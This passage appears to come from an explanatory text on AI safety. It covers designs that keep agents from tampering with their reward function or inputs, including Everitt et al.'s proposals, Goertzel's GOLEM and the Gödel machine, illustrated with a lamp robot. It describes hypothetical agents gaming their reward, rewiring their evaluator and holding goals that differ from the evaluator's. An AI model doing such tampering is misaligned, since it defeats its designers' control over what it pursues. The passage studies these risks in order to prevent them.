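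The other design uses the reward function that the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The designer doesn't need to specify how the user makes corrections, because the agent can learn this. But the agent may ignore a correction that the harmless policy would never have prompted.

To address input tampering, the paper builds on Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals to score histories or beliefs. It adds that scoring beliefs creates a new problem, because the reward function depends on how the beliefs are stored. Suppose the lamp robot stores its belief as a pair of numbers, and its reward function uses the first, which is the probability that the lamp is lit. If further training reverses the order, a 90% belief that the lamp is lit changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The reward function now rewards the belief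 that the lamp is dark, although the function itself hasn't changed. An agent that plans for such changes may have a motive to keep its old predictive model, or to update the reward function to match the new one. An agent that ignores them has no such motive, but its designer must make sure that the reward function still reads its beliefs correctly.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, designers can combine these methods so that neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal. The methods don't help designers choose a good reward function. Everitt and colleagues also mention the alternative of isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they don't expect it to keep working as agents become more capable.

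### GOLEM

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's GOLEM design separates the part that evaluates goals from the program that searches for better programs. This lets the system rewrite much of itself while one fixed evaluator continues evaluating the results.

A lamp robot built on this principle could have an acting program, which controls the robot, and a search program, which proposes replacements for the acting program. A predictor estimates what would happen in the room under each proposal. The evaluator contains the condition "the lamp is lit", and neither the acting program nor the search program can write to the evaluator.

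In one cycle, the search program proposes two replacements. One grips the key with both hands, which raises the chance of picking it up from 0.9 to 0.99. The other reports success and stops. The predictor works out the likely results of each, and the evaluator scores them:

| Program | Predicted chance of a lit lamp |
|---|---|
| present program | 0.729 |
| grips the key with both hands | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.802 |
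| reports success and stops | 0 |

The system installs the program that uses both hands, runs it in the corridor and records what happens. The next cycle starts with 0.802 as the score to beat. The program that reports success does not score higher for rating itself well, because the evaluator never uses that rating. Like the realistic agent, the system uses its present goal to score the future, but here the system's layout enforces this.

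Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which Everitt and colleagues use as an example of self-modification, may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Hibbard reports that this includes the utility function, which the machine can change only if it first proves that the change is useful according to the current one. A proof is much harder to find than an estimate, so the lamp robot above could improve in many cases where a Gödel machine would have to wait, but the robot has to trust its predictor.

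That trust becomes riskier as the search gets larger. Suppose the predictor mistakenly gives one useless program in a thousand a score of 0.95. Among 100 useless proposals, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets this score. Among 10,000, it is almost certain that at least one does, and the system will then install a useless program instead of the one that works. Trying out each winner in a real room before installing it would catch many of these mistakes.

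The predictions also have to extend far enough into the future. Suppose a program would light the lamp tonight and use the robot's arm to rewire the evaluator tomorrow. If the predictions end tonight, this program scores the same as one that is just as good at lighting the lamp but would leave the evaluator alone. The barrier between the parts is only as strong as the hardware, since the robot can reach its own computer.

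Keeping the evaluator separate also preserves any mistakes in it, because every cycle selects for the condition the designer wrote, even if that condition is only "the reading is bright". The evaluator does not change when the system replaces its world-model, so the system needs some way to carry the meaning of "lamp" over to the new model.

The system selects programs only by their predicted results, so the acting program may have a different goal from the evaluator's, even if the evaluator is correct and the predictions are accurate. The same may be true of a trained network.
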